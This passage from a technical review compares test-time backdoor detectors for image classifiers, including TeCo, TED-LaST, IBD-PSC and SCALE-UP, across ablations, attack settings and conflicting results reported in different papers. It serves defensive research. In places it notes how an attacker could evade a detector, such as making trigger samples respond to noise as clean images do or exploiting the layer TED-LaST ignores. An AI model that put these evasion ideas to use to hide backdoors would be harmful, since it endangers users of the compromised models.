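TeCo seems to work mainly by comparing an image's response to noise with its response to another type of corruption. Noise combined with any one other group of corruptions gave at least 0.900, while the twelve corruptions without noise gave only 0.771. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that TeCo needs diverse corruptions.

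Another ablation fits this reading. TeCo measures the spread of its 15 recorded severities by their standard deviation. Replacing that with the quartile deviation, which ignores roughly the lowest and highest quarter of the values, cut the average AUROC from 0.944 to 0.708. The three noise corruptions are a fifth of the list, so the quartile deviation can leave them out if they alone differ from the rest. A defender with little computing power could use only the noise and weather corruptions, which takes at most 35 model calls instead of 75 and gives an AUROC of 0.907. An attacker with the same information could concentrate on making trigger samples respond to noise as clean images do.

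Mo and colleagues tested the two additions that distinguish TED-LaST from TED, which tracks an input's nearest neighbours through the layers. One addition is a separate outlier detector for each predicted class. Against the Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was highest when the detector was fitted only to clean images of the predicted class. Adding images from one unrelated class caused the largest drop, and each further class lowered the AUROC by less. This supports the explanation that pooling classes makes the detector accept too many kinds of path through the layers.

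The other addition weights each layer by how well it separates the clean classes. Weighted layers did better than unweighted ones in every comparison. The advantage grew as Mo and colleagues restricted the test to trigger samples whose ranks changed less through the network, which are the hardest to detect. The weights have a possible weakness that the ablation doesn't address. Mo and colleagues rescale them for each class so that the layer that separates that class best gets a weight of 1 and the layer that separates it worst gets 0. The detector therefore ignores the worst layer for that class, and an attacker with similar clean data could work out which layer that is.

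### Varying a setting

Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC on BadNets, WaNet and BATT, enlarging the parameters by factors from 1 to 2. A factor of 1 leaves the network unchanged, so the score is the original network's confidence. Detection improved as the factor rose and levelled off at about 1.5. Factors below 1, which shrink the parameters, lowered the AUROC and brought the F1 score close to zero.

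The plateau results partly from how the defender chooses layers. The defender keeps adding layers until the altered network misclassifies most clean images, so a smaller factor requires altering more layers. If the increases simply multiplied, ten layers at a factor of 1.5 would enlarge the features about 58 times, and six layers at a factor of 2 would enlarge them 64 times. The increases don't multiply exactly in real networks, but adding layers makes up for much of the difference between factors.

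Hou and colleagues also used BadNets, WaNet and BATT to choose the number of altered networks (five) and the error-rate threshold for selecting layers (60%). A real defender would have no trigger samples to make these choices with. The results against the other ten attacks are therefore better evidence of how IBD-PSC would perform in practice.

The maximum severity of the corruptions mainly affects how much computation TeCo needs. Liu and colleagues varied it from 1 to 5, which raises the maximum number of extra model calls from 15 to 75. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was about 0.918 at every setting. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 0.884 over the five settings, compared with 0.920 at the highest, so using fewer model calls there weakens detection.

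At a maximum severity of 1, TeCo records a 1 for each corruption that changes the label and a 2 for each that doesn't. If $p$ is the share of corruptions that change the label, the score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which can't exceed 0.5. In general, the score can't exceed half the maximum severity. A defender who lowers the maximum to 1 or 2 to save computation must also lower the threshold, because no input's score would exceed TeCo's fixed threshold of 1.

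At the usual maximum of 5, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 barely changed average accuracy (from about 79% to 78%) but had large, opposite effects on individual datasets. On convolutional networks, it reduced accuracy on GTSRB from 92% to 78% and raised it on Tiny-ImageNet from 65% to 79%.

### Varying the attack

Liu and colleagues tested whether the target label affects TeCo's performance by training 30 backdoored networks on GTSRB, with ten target labels for each of three attacks. TeCo's lowest AUROC was 0.874 for Blended, 0.908 for SSBA and 0.919 for WaNet, and the standard deviation across labels was between 0.010 and 0.021. Hou and colleagues did the same for IBD-PSC on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, WaNet and BATT. The average AUROC was above 0.96 for each attack, with a standard deviation generally below 0.02.

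Because each target label needs a newly trained network, these experiments also give a rough idea of how much detection varies between training runs.

Changing the attack's structure affected detection more than changing its target. TeCo's average AUROC on GTSRB fell from 0.940 against single-target attacks to 0.775 against all-to-all attacks, and STRIP's fell from 0.690 to 0.393. FreqDetector, which examines the image without querying the network, stayed at about 0.79.

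Hou and colleagues also tested a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 CIFAR-10 images, which is lower than in their main experiment. IBD-PSC still worked at this rate, though less well, with an AUROC of 0.955 against BadNets and 0.913 against BATT. Both attacks still succeeded more than 96% of the time. The more detailed results contradict the claim that IBD-PSC's AUROC stays above 0.98 at rates from 2% to 10%, since they list 0.966 for WaNet at 2%.

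Liu and colleagues trained backdoored GTSRB networks on images that they had sometimes corrupted, which exposed the networks to the kinds of damage that TeCo applies. TeCo's AUROC fell only slightly, from between 0.914 and 0.939 to about 0.90. This training resembles an adaptive attack, but it doesn't push clean and trigger samples to respond alike, as their evasion term does. With that term, TeCo's AUROC against SSBA on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.591. The experiment with corrupted training images, taken alone, would therefore make TeCo seem much harder to evade than it is.

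### The same detector in different papers

The detectors' designers and Hou and colleagues tested TeCo and SCALE-UP on some of the same attacks on CIFAR-10. The SCALE-UP figures are for the version that uses clean images, which is the one Hou and colleagues ran:

| Detector | Attack | AUROC, designers | AUROC, Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | BadNets | 0.911 | 0.998 |
| TeCo | Blended | 0.935 | 0.675 |
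| TeCo | Input-aware | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| TeCo | WaNet | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| SCALE-UP | BadNets | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| SCALE-UP | WaNet | 0.925 | 0.672 |
| SCALE-UP | ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 |

Most of the results agree closely, so a general error in running either detector is unlikely. The two large gaps, for TeCo on Blended and SCALE-UP on WaNet, are each about 0.25, more than ten times the standard deviation across target labels. Ordinary variation between training runs probably doesn't explain gaps that large. Failed triggers don't explain them either, because all these attacks succeeded almost every time.

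The two tests of TeCo on Blended used similar networks, a PreActResNet-18 in the designers' test and a ResNet-18 in the later one. Changing the architecture can greatly affect TeCo's performance. In the designers' tests, its AUROC against BadNets on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.911 to 0.682 when Liu and colleagues switched to a small transformer. Against Blended, however, it stayed between 0.917 and 0.982 over ten combinations of dataset and network. The trigger is a more likely cause of the different results. Blended lets the attacker choose the pattern and opacity, and a stronger pattern may survive corruptions that erase a faint one. Liu and colleagues took their attack settings from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, while Hou and colleagues used a different toolkit, BackdoorBox, for at least some of their attacks.

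For SCALE-UP on WaNet, the experiments differed in more ways. Guo and colleagues used a deeper network, ResNet-34, and mostly trained without data augmentation, whereas Hou and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the training images. Guo and colleagues also added a slightly noisy copy of every image to their test sets. The poisoning rate probably doesn't explain the different results, because Hou and colleagues tried five rates from 2% to 10% and SCALE-UP's AUROC never exceeded 0.766. Architecture alone probably doesn't explain them either. When Guo and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG-19, another convolutional network, on Tiny-ImageNet, the AUROC of the version without clean data fell from 0.943 to 0.893 for WaNet, although it fell from 0.948 to 0.767 for ISSBA.

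The best explanation for the difference between the two SCALE-UP results may be WaNet's "noise mode", which adds randomly warped images with correct labels to the training set. Hou and colleagues suspect it caused a similar difference for MSPC, a method derived from SCALE-UP for screening training data. Their result for MSPC against WaNet was much lower than the one MSPC's designers got, and they note that they used the noise mode and the designers did not. If Guo and colleagues also left it out, the two SCALE-UP results come from different attacks that are both called WaNet.

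A third team, Xu and colleagues, tested both detectors for their 2026 paper on PRISM, and their results support one side in each dispute. TeCo stopped nearly all Blended attacks, which is consistent with its designers' result. SCALE-UP stopped very few WaNet attacks, which fits the lower figure from Hou and colleagues.

Results for the older detectors used as baselines vary even more. Against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.283 in tests by Liu and colleagues and 0.962 in tests by Hou and colleagues. A mistake about the score's direction can't explain the whole gap, since reversing it would raise the lower figure only to 0.717. STRIP's results also vary within a single paper. Against BATT, Hou and colleagues measured 0.808 at a poisoning rate of 8% and 0.449 at 10%, with no steady trend over the five rates tested. A new detector's lead over STRIP in one experiment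 is therefore weak evidence of the new detector's quality.

TeCo's results against Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10 differ just as widely. Mo and colleagues report an F1 of 2.5%, and Hou and colleagues report 94.8%. The poisoning rate is a plausible cause here. Adap-Patch loses much of its stealth at high rates, and Hou and colleagues report using a 10% rate for attacks that poison data. Mo and colleagues also used a smaller network and a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

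All these comparisons come from teams that were proposing their own detector, and they had reason to tune it carefully but little reason to find out why a rival does badly. An evaluation by researchers without a competing method would be better evidence, especially if every detector examined the same trained networks. Using the same networks would remove differences in architecture, augmentation, trigger and poisoning rate. Hou and colleagues supplied their trained networks with their paper. Running the original SCALE-UP code on the WaNet network, and then on one trained without the noise mode, would show how much of the gap comes from the attack.
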